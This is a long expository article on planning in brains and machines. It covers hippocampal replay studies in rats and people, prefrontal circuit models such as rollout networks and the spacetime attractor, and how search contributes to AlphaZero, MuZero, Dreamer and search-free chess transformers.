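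The theory also doesn't explain how the brain could calculate gain, since it would have to know how a backup will change its policy before performing the backup. Mattar and Daw acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and intended the theory to describe ideal replay rather than the process that produces it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure facilitates spatial learning* avoids the calculation by making the chance of reactivation depend on the animal's experience and the structure of its surroundings. The paper also criticizes Mattar and Daw's model for applying the minimum gain to each step before adding the steps up, which makes gain grow automatically with the length of a sequence. This is why the totals in the track example contained 1, 2 and then 3 units. The objection weakens the theory's account of forward replay, but the backward sequence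 from newly found food doesn't depend on the minimum.

### Changing one's mind during a rest

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues looked for background planning in people in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018). In a brain scanner, 24 volunteers played a thief who searched four buildings for money. From the first room of each building, they could go left or right into another room, where they had two places to look. After learning the best route, they started directly in the left or right rooms. In two buildings, the amounts there had changed, so the other turn from the first room was now better. This phase included three 30-second rests. The volunteers then returned to the first room and chose four times, without seeing the results.

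This is the same kind of test as moving the food in the four-box maze. The volunteers tended to switch to the other turn in the changed buildings but not in the unchanged ones.

In each building, a face marked the first room and scenes marked the further rooms, or the other way round. The researchers could therefore use a classifier to measure how strongly activity during the rests resembled the response to the first room's category, which the volunteers had not seen since the earlier phase. In the changed buildings, people who showed more of this activity switched more (a rank correlation of 0.54, p = 0.007). In the unchanged buildings the correlation was −0.13, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.02). Activity for the further rooms did not significantly predict switching.

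With only 24 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. In separate analyses of buildings with steady and variable payouts, the correlation was significant only where payouts varied. It might also arise because people who remembered the first room better showed more activity for it during the rests, then worked out the new route when they had to choose. The unchanged buildings don't rule this out, because even people with a good memory had no reason to switch there. The scanner was also too slow to show whether activity for the first room was part of a sequence.

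Momennejad and colleagues also looked for what might trigger the activity. It declined from the first rest to the third, as did the volunteers' estimated prediction errors. Responses to surprise in several regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex, were related both to activity during the rests and to later switching. Prioritised sweeping predicts this, but a theory based on gain could also explain it, because most of the surprises were good.

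### Fast sequences in people

*Magnetoencephalography*, or MEG, measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, and can follow changes over milliseconds. Researchers train a classifier to recognise the activity that seeing each object evokes, then test whether activity for one object tends to follow activity for another after a fixed delay. Kurth-Nelson, Economides and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Sequences of Non-spatial State Representations in Humans*, used this method while people chose paths through a set of six objects. When no object was on the screen, activity for about four objects appeared in sequence within roughly 120 milliseconds, about 40 milliseconds apart. The sequences followed the permitted paths backwards.

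*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) linked such sequences to the usefulness of planning. Each of the 24 volunteers did 144 trials, which switched unpredictably between two imaginary worlds. Each world had two paths of three pictures, and each path ended in a reward of 0 to 9 points that drifted over time. A trial began with a choice between two shapes, one for each path. Each world had two such pairs of shapes, both leading to the same two paths.

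Suppose a diamond has just led to a high reward, and the next trial in that world offers the other pair, which includes a pentagon that leads to the same path. A simple model-free learner has learned nothing about the pentagon, but someone who knows the structure will choose it. The volunteers made this inference well, since the last reward affected their choices about equally whether they saw the same pair or the other one.

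Before a choice, the researchers found forward sequences with delays of 70 to 80 milliseconds between pictures, and others with delays of 190 to 200 milliseconds. The faster sequences were stronger when the pair of shapes had changed, which is when knowledge of the structure is useful. The regression coefficient for this change was 0.14, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.22. For paths in the other world it was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The faster sequences strengthened both for the path the person went on to choose and for the one they rejected, as would be expected if the person were comparing the two. The slower sequences were not related to anything the researchers measured.

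After the points appeared, there were also backward sequences, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. The sequences for the other world's paths were stronger when that world had come up less often in recent trials (coefficient 0.05, p = 0.014). This coefficient is on a different scale from the first, so the two can't be compared. When this replay was stronger and the other world came up next, people's choices followed their learned values more closely. The researchers therefore proposed that replay supports planning before a choice and preserves memories after feedback.

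The first of these effects is good evidence that replay increases when planning is useful. It is weaker evidence that replay produces the choice, because people only needed to know which path each shape led to and could have chosen without stepping through the pictures. The measure of replay is also a statistical average over several seconds, so it doesn't show that a particular sequence led to a particular decision. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain could help, but *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* notes that few human studies of replay have used them.

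Wimmer and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people used a new reward to update the values of their other options straight after feedback. Replay in that experiment ran backwards, with a delay of 160 milliseconds, and was stronger for experiences that promised more benefit to later choices, as the theory of gain and need predicts. Volunteers in Wimmer's task didn't know which world would come next, so they had more reason to wait. If this explains the difference, people can do similar work at different times, depending on when it is most useful.

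*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* describes two possible roles for replay away from a task. It might maintain a world model for later planning, or it might store a policy in advance and so reduce the need to plan at the time of choice. If it stores a policy, people who replay more away from the task should replay less before choices. Wimmer and colleagues found that people whose replay after feedback more strongly favoured the less visited world showed less replay before choices (r = −0.52). But they interpret the replay after feedback as preserving memory, so this trade-off doesn't show that the replay stored a policy.

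### Updating values, keeping memories or building a map

Replay may have more than one purpose. In *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*, Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry (2018) found evidence that it is involved in both maintaining memories and making decisions. It is hard to find cases where these two explanations predict different results.

If replay protects memories from fading, it should favour experiences the animal has not had recently, regardless of the reward they brought. Gillespie's rats replayed arms of the maze they had not visited recently, and Wimmer's volunteers showed a similar preference. The simple gain-and-need theory doesn't explain the human result. Nothing new had happened in the other world, so replaying it had no new information to pass back and should have had almost no gain. A modified theory could explain the result if stored values fade with time,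 because restoring a faded value can improve a later choice.

If replay builds a map, it should connect places according to how they fit together, even if they were never visited in that order and there was no reward. In *Human Replay Spontaneously Reorganizes Experience*, people learned a rule for rearranging a series of objects and then saw new objects in the wrong order. During a rest afterwards, their brains replayed the new objects in the order the rule implied. This fits map building better than value updating. But reverse sequences became much more common after a reward, which map building alone doesn't explain. The two accounts also overlap. Mattar and Daw point out that replay could update a successor representation using the same priorities it would use to update values.

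Researchers could separate the explanations by emptying a feeder in two mazes that the rats know equally well, only one of which has another feeder worth visiting. The surprise would be the same in both. Gain predicts more reverse replay in the maze with the other feeder, whereas prioritised sweeping predicts reverse replay in both. Memory maintenance and map building give no obvious reason for a difference. Researchers could also interrupt replay of only one path. The rat should then keep choosing by old values along that path if replay updates values, or begin to forget the path if replay maintains memories.

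### A wider meaning of planning

In their 2026 review, *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is*, Mattar and Daw propose that planning is a broad class of computations in which simulation supports learning, often well before a decision (abstract, reproduced in part by Unbound Medicine). They treat simulating and then choosing as only one kind of planning, and argue that neuroscientists have relied too heavily on an analogy with search algorithms.

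Omnicuris' *The Neuroscience of Planning* outlines three arguments in the review. Replay often occurs when no choice is pending, which suggests that it trains other circuits. Grid cells may represent relations between distant places, which would let the brain find a direction without simulating every step between them. The prefrontal cortex may learn from experience how to plan for different kinds of task.

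The first of these has the most support from the experiments on replay. Neurobriefs cites a 2025 review by van der Meer and Bendor, which found little evidence that awake replay directly steers rodents' choices. But this isn't evidence that replay serves as training, and Momennejad's correlation can't show that activity during a rest caused the later change of mind. The wider definition also leaves unclear which replay counts as planning. If the replay that Wimmer and colleagues found after feedback only keeps a memory from fading, it helps people plan later but isn't itself planning. To count it as planning even in the wider sense, researchers would need to show that it changes what people have learned to do.

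## How could a circuit of neurons compute a plan?

A replayed route can affect behaviour only if some circuit uses it. The most likely candidate is the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) note in *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* that learned responses to a stimulus and repeated choices survive damage there, and that even mice without a cortex can solve some spatial memory tasks. Problems appear when behaviour has to change, for example when the rewarded option switches or when different goals matter at different times. Damage to one prefrontal area, the prelimbic cortex, also makes rodents act more from habit, according to *Long-term memory, synaptic plasticity and dopamine in rodent medial prefrontal cortex*.

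In *The Neural Representation of Prospective Choice during Spatial Planning and Decisions*, Kaplan, King and colleagues (2017) scanned 29 people while they planned routes through mazes that needed almost no learning. Each maze appeared for 3.25 seconds. Shallow mazes had one junction and two routes to the goal, while deep mazes had a second junction further on and four routes. One junction then lit up, and the participant had to give the direction of the shortest route from there. In deep mazes, people didn't know which junction would light up, so they had to plan both choices.

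Two areas near the front of the prefrontal cortex were more active when the second choice was hard because the paths from that junction were close in length. The area towards the side responded this way whether the first choice was easy or hard, while the area near the midline responded most when the second choice was hard and the first was easy. Activity in the midline area was also more closely coupled with activity in the hippocampus in deep mazes than in shallow ones, and before correct answers than before wrong ones. But the scans were too slow to show whether people tried the routes one at a time or weighed them all together. Two models of how a circuit might plan differ on this point.

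### Simulating one route at a time

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an artificial network to find a hidden reward in a 4 × 4 maze. At each step, the network can either move or pause to plan. Each time it reaches the reward, the game moves it to a random square, and it has to find its way back. Each maze lasts 20 seconds, so pausing to plan leaves less time to collect rewards.

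The network has 100 units and is *recurrent*, which means that its activity at one step feeds into the next:

h_k = φ(x_k, h_k−1)

Here h_k is the network's activity at step k, and x_k is its input. The input includes the network's location, the walls, its last action and reward, and the time elapsed. The function φ depends on the connection weights. From h_k, the network computes a probability for each of the four directions of movement and for a rollout. It also predicts the next square and the location of the reward, and these predictions serve as its world model.

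In a rollout, the network samples a move from its own policy, uses its world model to predict where the move would lead, and takes that prediction as its next input, as if it had made the move. It repeats this until it has simulated eight moves or predicts that it has reached the goal. It then returns to the activity it had before the rollout and receives two extra inputs, the list of simulated moves and a signal for whether they reached the goal. The researchers interpret the recurrent network as the prefrontal cortex, the world model as the hippocampus and the rollout as replay.

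A move takes 400 milliseconds of the 20 seconds and a rollout takes 120, so a rollout is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of revealing a route that is two moves shorter. The expected saving is 0.2 × 2 × 400 = 160 milliseconds, which is more than the 120 the rollout takes. The network learns by trial and error, over eight million training episodes, when rollouts tend to save more time than they take, without ever calculating the expected saving. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so a rollout could alter the network's choices only by altering its activity.

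The trained networks used a rollout on about 30 per cent of their steps. The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts that started from the same maze, square and pattern of activity. The network became more likely to take the first simulated move after a rollout that reached the goal, and less likely after one that missed. Its routes got shorter when the researchers forced it to do more rollouts before setting off, up to at least 15. Most of this benefit disappeared when they blocked the feedback from the rollouts, so extra processing time alone doesn't explain it. The network also collected fewer rewards when it did the same number of rollouts at random times.

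This is much better causal evidence than anyone has for replay in animals, but it comes from a network that its designers equipped to do rollouts. To compare the network with people, the researchers had 94 people play the same game online and estimated how long they thought before each move, after allowing for the time they needed to see the maze and press a key. People thought longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trip, and the network did more rollouts in the same situations. Across individual moves, people's thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of doing a rollout and 0.27 with distance to the goal. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which was still above chance, so the network explains only a little of the variation in thinking time that distance doesn't.

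To compare the network with replay, the researchers reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats in a maze whose walls and "home" location changed between sessions. Before trips home, replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through home more often. Replays that reached home were also more likely than those that didn't to begin with the rat's next move, as in the network. The researchers found no such difference before trips to a randomly chosen location, when the rat couldn't have known where to go.

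A rat that already knew the way home might replay a good route without needing to, so the researchers also looked at pauses that contained at least three replays. If each replay improves the rat's policy, later replays should be better than earlier ones, and the third did reach home more reliably than the first (p = 0.009). But the same pattern would appear if rats stopped replaying once a replay had succeeded, because pauses with three replays would then mostly be ones in which the first two had failed. Unlike people, the rats didn't pause longer when home was further away, but they had to wait several seconds for the next reward anyway, so thinking may not have delayed it.

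### Holding several future steps at once

A rollout takes time because the network simulates its steps in order. The *spacetime attractor*, a theory from Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, describes a circuit that computes all the steps at the same time. The theory builds on recordings from animals holding a sequence in memory.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes an experiment by Xie and colleagues (2022) in which monkeys saw a sequence of three targets, chosen from six, and after a delay had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, prefrontal activity separated into three nearly independent sets of patterns, one for each position in the sequence. The second target, for example, could therefore be read from the activity with little interference from the first and third.

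El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, trained 13 mice on a series of tasks. In each task, the mice collected water from four places on a 3 × 3 grid in a repeating order, and the places changed from task to task. On the first lap of a new task, experienced mice often took the shortest path from the fourth place back to the first, although they had never made that trip for a reward.

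The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex of seven of the mice. About three-quarters of the neurons tracked the mouse's progress towards its next reward, whatever the distance. Some of them also fired at a fixed lag after a particular step, such as two rewards after the mouse visited a certain place. The lag varied from neuron to neuron, so together they encoded the whole upcoming sequence at every moment.

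These animals had already seen or practised their sequences. The recordings are good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can hold several future steps at once, but they don't show that it can work out steps the animal has never learned.

### Settling on a whole route

Jensen and colleagues propose that the same arrangement could compute new routes. In their model, each neuron stands for a place at a particular time. One neuron fires if the animal is at square 3 now, and another fires if the animal expects to be there in two moves. The neurons for each time form a group and inhibit each other, because the animal can't be in two places at once. Each neuron excites the neurons in neighbouring groups that represent squares one move away, so the connections between groups are a copy of the map. The group for the present receives the animal's location as input, and each later group receives the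 reward that will be available at each square at that time.

An *attractor* is a pattern of activity that a network settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. Fruit flies track their heading with a ring of neurons in which each stable pattern represents one direction. In the spacetime attractor, each stable pattern represents a route.

The model is a form of *planning as inference*, which treats success as given and works out which route would probably have led to it:

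P(route | success) ∝ P(success | route) × P(route)

A route through a wall has a probability of zero, and a route that collects more reward makes success more likely. The circuit approximates this calculation, and its activity stops changing when

r(δ,i) ∝ e^(βR(δ,i)) × [Σ_j A(i,j) r(δ−1,j)] × [Σ_k A(k,i) r(δ+1,k)]

Here r(δ,i) is the activity of the neuron that represents being at square i after δ moves. R(δ,i) is the reward at that square and time, and β sets how strongly rewards count. A(i,j) is 1 if the animal can move from square j to square i, and 0 otherwise. The first bracket adds up the support from squares the animal could have come from, and the second adds up the support from squares it could go to next. (The first and last groups have only one neighbour, so their equations have only one bracket.) Because the terms are multiplied, a neuron falls silent if either bracket is zero.

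Imagine a 3 × 3 grid with squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, and a wall between 5 and 6. The animal is at square 1, and there will be food at square 6 in three moves. The only route that reaches it in time is 1, 2, 3, 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the inputs fix the first and last groups straight away, while the two middle groups start with equal activity for every square and update in rounds.

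| Group | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One move ahead | all squares equal | 2 and 4, half each | 2 |
| Two moves ahead | all squares equal | 3 and 9, half each | 3 |
| Three moves ahead | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first round, the animal's location supports squares 2 and 4, which are next to square 1, and the food supports squares 3 and 9, which are next to square 6. In the second round, each middle group narrows the options in the other. Square 2 borders square 3, but square 4 borders neither 3 nor 9, so the neuron for 4 stops firing. The neuron for 9 also stops, because square 9 borders neither 2 nor 4. The circuit has found the route without simulating the dead end through square 4. The full model does this more gradually, with 400 small updates before each move.

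The animal then moves to the most active square in the "one move ahead" group, which is square 2. The pattern has to shift by one group, so that square 2 is now the present, square 3 is one move ahead and square 6 is two moves ahead. The inputs drive this shift, because the animal has moved and the food is one step nearer in time. Extra connections in the model, active only briefly after each move, also copy each group's activity into the group before it. After the next move, only squares 3 and 6 remain. This lets the animal follow the route without working it out again. El-Gaby's team saw prefrontal activity shift in a similar way as mice went round their loop.

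When two routes are equally good, the circuit represents both at first and then settles on one, though not the same one every time. It settles quickly, but it can get stuck on a worse plan. In the simulations, it normally settled on a shorter route over a longer one, but if the activity started close to the longer route, it stayed there.

### Rewards that move

Jensen and colleagues tested the model on four tasks in 4 × 4 mazes, with at most six moves per trial. The goal stayed in one place throughout the first task, changed between trials in the second and moved during each trial in the third. In the fourth, every square had a random reward between −1 and +1 that changed at every step, so accepting a loss now could lead to a larger gain later.

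A temporal-difference learner, which is model-free, could solve only the first task. An agent with a successor representation could also solve the second, but it predicts how often it will visit a square, not when. Someone with a restaurant booking in two hours and a cinema ticket in four needs to know when to be at each place, as well as that both are worth visiting. Only the spacetime attractor did well on all four tasks.

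The comparison favours the new model because it was the only one that represented time. A successor representation could also handle changing rewards if each of its states combined a place and a time, though with 16 squares and six steps it would need 96 × 96 = 9,216 entries. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that such an agent would do well on the fourth task. In the public reviews of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one reviewer concluded that the paper's main contribution is a way to represent the future in a circuit, more than a new planning algorithm.

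### What trained networks learned

The researchers wired the spacetime attractor by hand, so it shows only that such a circuit can plan. They also trained ordinary recurrent networks of 800 units on the fourth task. Training rewarded the networks only for producing the best next move, and penalised high activity and strong connections. The networks received the rewards for the whole trial as input before the first move and had to remember what they needed.

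Although nothing in the training required it, these networks represented every later step of the route. Linear decoders could read the planned location at each future time, even for starting squares left out of the decoders' training. The activity also shifted forward after each move, as in the handmade model. Connections between the patterns for successive steps correlated at 0.91 with the map of the maze, but also at 0.72 with the maps of other mazes, presumably because mazes on the same grid share many passages.

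The result depended on the task. Networks trained with a single fixed or moving goal didn't reliably develop such representations, and they failed when tested on the fourth task. Networks with fewer than about 300 units also did poorly on it. This task dependence partly answers a reviewer who suspected that networks trained on any task with future time steps might develop such representations. It also suggests that a brain would have little reason to build a circuit that uses so many resources for simple problems, and that many standard laboratory tasks may not engage it.

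A network with a map built into its connections can adapt to new walls without changing those connections. Networks that got a new maze on every trial, with the walls as an input, planned nearly as well as those trained on a single maze. They represented moves between squares as well as locations, and the input for a wall inhibited the neurons for the moves it blocked.

### Is it an attractor, and where do the rewards come from?

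The editors judged the evidence in the first version solid for most claims but questioned whether the activity behaves like an attractor. One reviewer asked whether a route would persist without constant input. In the version that eLife published in October 2026, Jensen and colleagues show that the route did not persist in the handmade model when they removed the reward input after the circuit had settled. Instead, the activity spread out around the animal's current location. The circuit's stable patterns therefore depend on its inputs, unlike those of a ring attractor.

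The trained networks did resist small disturbances. When the researchers strongly stimulated one location on a slightly worse route, the network switched to that entire route, including steps they hadn't stimulated. It switched back when the stimulation ended, whereas the handmade circuit could stay on the new route. So the connections link the steps of a route together, although the term "attractor" fits the result only loosely.

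Another reviewer objected that the reward inputs might already contain most of the plan, since they specify what each place will offer at each future time. In the 3 × 3 example, though, the inputs specified only the start and the food, and the circuit computed squares 2 and 3. The objection is stronger as a criticism that the theory leaves out how to predict where food will be three moves from now, which can be the hardest part of a problem.

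One reviewer also saw the short planning horizon, at most six moves in the main tasks, as a serious limitation. The model reliably found routes of 15 moves, and sometimes 30, in a larger maze without noise when the distance to the goal was known in advance. When its connections were noisy or its reward input was too strong, it could instead represent an impossible jump from the start to the goal. The researchers also linked a circuit that planned a sequence of regions to one that planned the squares within them, and together the two could plan a journey of 40 moves. This is a plausible way to plan further ahead, but the researchers supplied the regions themselves.

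### Which recordings would separate the two?

The two models predict different activity before an animal sets off. If the brain plans through rollouts, the hippocampus should represent one route at a time, and prefrontal activity should change after each, shifting towards the first move of a route that turned out better than expected and away from the first move of one that turned out worse. If the prefrontal cortex works like a spacetime attractor, the neurons for the first, second and third steps should be active together, and activity for competing routes should overlap before the network settles on one.

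To test this, researchers would need to record from both regions while an animal works out a route it has never taken. They would also have to examine individual trials, because rollouts that happen one after another, but in a different order on each trial, would look simultaneous once averaged.

den Bakker and Kloosterman, in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, report that prefrontal neurons in rats signal the upcoming choice independently of hippocampal ripples. If so, the prefrontal cortex may not need a replay for every choice. However, reviewers were unconvinced that different groups of neurons represent distant places during ripples and at other times, and a signal of the coming choice could reflect habit as easily as planning.

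Stimulation would be a more direct test. If the spacetime attractor model is right, activating the neurons for "square 3 in two moves" should draw the animal to square 3 after two moves, not immediately. The rollout model doesn't predict neurons with such a delayed effect. Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) says the team also plans to test whether neurons that represent incompatible futures inhibit each other and whether neurons for different parts of the same future excite each other.

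A brain could use both mechanisms. The attractor needs connections that match the map, and these take time to learn, so an animal in an unfamiliar kind of place might have to simulate routes one by one. In a familiar kind of place, it could settle on a route quickly even if the rewards had changed. The two mechanisms could also work together, with the prefrontal cortex finding promising routes and the hippocampus simulating them. Kaplan and colleagues found coupling between the two regions, which fits this idea but fits the rollout model just as well.

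Researchers could look for such a division of labour by recording from the same animals as a new maze becomes familiar. If it exists, hippocampal sequences before a choice should become less important, while prefrontal connections should come to match the maze. The rewards would have to keep changing, because otherwise the animals could form a habit instead of planning.

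## What does explicit search add to a trained network?

Researchers have to infer whether an animal searches, but they know that a program such as AlphaZero does because its designers wrote the search. They can also switch the search off and measure how much worse the program plays. AlphaZero, from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that it won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's search had to be far more selective.

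### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability P for each move and a value v for the position, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). The search uses both to build a tree, one position at a time. For each move in the tree, it stores P, N (the number of simulations that have taken the move) and Q (the average value of the positions those simulations reached).

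Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the steps for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Each simulation starts at the current position and, at every position already in the tree, selects the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

ΣN is the number of simulations that have taken any move from s, and c is a constant. The term after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search therefore relies on the network's move probabilities at first and on its own results later.

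Suppose c = 1 and the search has run 16 simulations from a position with three moves.

| Move | N | Q | P | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| B | 5 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The next simulation takes C, even though C has the lowest average so far. It then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds this position to the tree (*expansion*), and the network evaluates it. Suppose the new position comes after one reply, so it is the program's turn again, and the network gives it a value of −0.4.

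In the *backup*, the search passes this value back along the path and reverses its sign at each turn, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. The opponent's reply receives +0.4 and C receives −0.4. C now has two visits and an average of

(0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.10

In the next simulation, C's total is 0.31 and A's is 0.69, so the search returns to A. If the new position had been worth +0.8, C's average would have risen to 0.5 and its total to 0.91, and the search would have continued with C.

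When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits. One overly high evaluation usually doesn't lead to many visits for a move, because later simulations bring its average back down. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo also evaluated positions by playing quick simulated games to the end. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stop at the new position and use the network's estimate of its value, much as a person in the plan-until-habit scheme stops planning and relies on a habitual value.

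The search also trains the network. After self-play games, the training process adjusts P towards the share of visits each move received and v towards the result of the game. A better network then guides a better search, which supplies better training targets. Switching off the search in a trained AlphaZero therefore removes only part of what search contributed, since the network has already learned from millions of searches.

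### Searching with a learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows a move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a substitute for them. It has three functions:

s₀ = h(observations)

r, s′ = g(s,a)

P, v = f(s)

The function h turns what the program has observed into a *hidden state*, a large set of numbers. The function g takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes a hidden state and gives the move probabilities and the value. The tree search works much as in AlphaZero, but each node holds a hidden state instead of a board.

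MuZero's training runs the model five steps along a sequence of real moves and corrects its predictions of reward, value and move probabilities. It doesn't require the hidden state to contain enough information to redraw the board or screen. In the four-box maze, such a model could ignore the colour of the walls, and could even use the same hidden state for two halls if the same choices and rewards followed from both. The search is restricted to legal moves only at the start of the tree. Further on, it could try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, so the network has to learn from experience to give illegal moves low probabilities and to keep the value constant once a game is over.

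MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it in Go, and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied how strongly training rewarded a MuZero-style model for reconstructing what it had observed, and found no clear trend in playing strength in Go or the Atari game Breakout.

### Using imagination to train a policy

Dreamer also learns a world model, but it doesn't search when it acts. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with three parts: the world model, an *actor* that chooses actions, and a *critic* that estimates values. During training, the actor and the world model generate an imagined rollout of 16 steps from a remembered situation, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come later. The actor becomes more likely to repeat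 actions that turned out better than the critic expected. In the real environment, the actor picks an action "without lookahead".

Dreamer does background planning, like Dyna, but with a neural network in place of a table of values. Its predecessor, PlaNet, instead used its world model to choose actions at decision time, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

Much of Dreamer's estimate of future reward comes from its critic. Dreamer uses a discount factor of 0.997, so if every step brought the same reward, the 16 steps of an imagined rollout would account for less than 5 per cent of the total value. The rollout mainly predicts how an action changes the situation in the short term, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from there.

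Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of easier tasks. It had to obtain 12 items in order, in a new random world each time, and every training run succeeded. It also outscored MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing power. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the agents differ in many other ways. For example, Dreamer, unlike MuZero, learns to reconstruct its input, and its performance depended mostly on this part of its training. Reconstruction gives a network something to learn from in every image, which probably helps most where rewards are rare.

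Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) went further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* with Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft without practicing in the game itself. Its world model learned from recorded video, only a small part of which had to include the players' actions. The policy first learned to imitate the recorded players and then improved by practicing inside the world model. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so an agent can achieve a distant goal without searching at decision time if it has practiced enough beforehand.

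Other recent systems do plan at decision time. V-JEPA 2-AC's developers trained it first on over a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of actions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it can plan movements for real robot arms without training on the particular task. Planners of this kind usually work in a *latent* space, the model's own compact description of a scene. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) describes how they simulate many candidate action sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted score, based, for example, on the remaining distance to a goal.

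*stable-worldmodel* (2026) contrasts *model predictive control* with training a policy in advance. The trade-off is the same as between model-based and model-free choice, except that a planner with a learned model can take on a new goal only if the model covers what the goal requires.

### Switching off the search

In Go, search raised AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. With search and five seconds per move, the program was rated 5,185. Its network alone, which played the move with the highest probability, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

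The difference is smaller in chess but still large. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. Each program played in three ways.

| Program | Move probabilities only | Values only | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
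| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Playing from values alone means trying each legal move and evaluating the resulting position, which is a one-step search. Full search added 478 rating points over this for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. A player rated 440 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent against them.

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without searching. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15 billion examples. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It compares the moves without generating the positions that would follow.

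The largest network, with 270 million parameters, had a tournament rating of 2,299. In fast online games against people, it reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6 per cent). Memorization can't explain its puzzle score, since only 1.33 per cent of the positions had appeared in training.

These results show how much of a search's output a network can learn to produce directly. They don't show that search is unnecessary, because producing the training examples took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time. The network also remained 412 points weaker in the tournament than the version of Stockfish used to train it. Whether such a network looks ahead within a single pass is a separate question.

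Without search, the network also sometimes fails to win a completely won position. Several moves may all have a predicted winning chance of nearly 100 per cent, so it can switch from one winning plan to another without carrying out either. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated them all above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, so the program's results include a little help from search. The program did less well against other programs than against people, perhaps because people resign lost positions or fail to punish its occasional tactical errors.

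### Search as a teacher

A program can use search to learn, to choose actions, or both. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues separated these uses by training several versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and Go on a small board (*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2020). In the table, an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100.

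| Where the agent used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to learn) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

Search during training added almost 44 points, and search in the final test added about 10. Searching during training gave the network better moves to imitate and led the agent into more useful situations to learn from. Search trees only two steps deep were enough to train a reasonably good policy, even in Sokoban and Go.

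The median doesn't show how much the tasks differed. Search during the final test was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-jointed pendulum upright, but made little difference in most other tasks. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular tests, perhaps including Sokoban, don't require much planning from an agent that has practised them. If so, the 10 points depend as much on which tests were chosen as on how useful search is.

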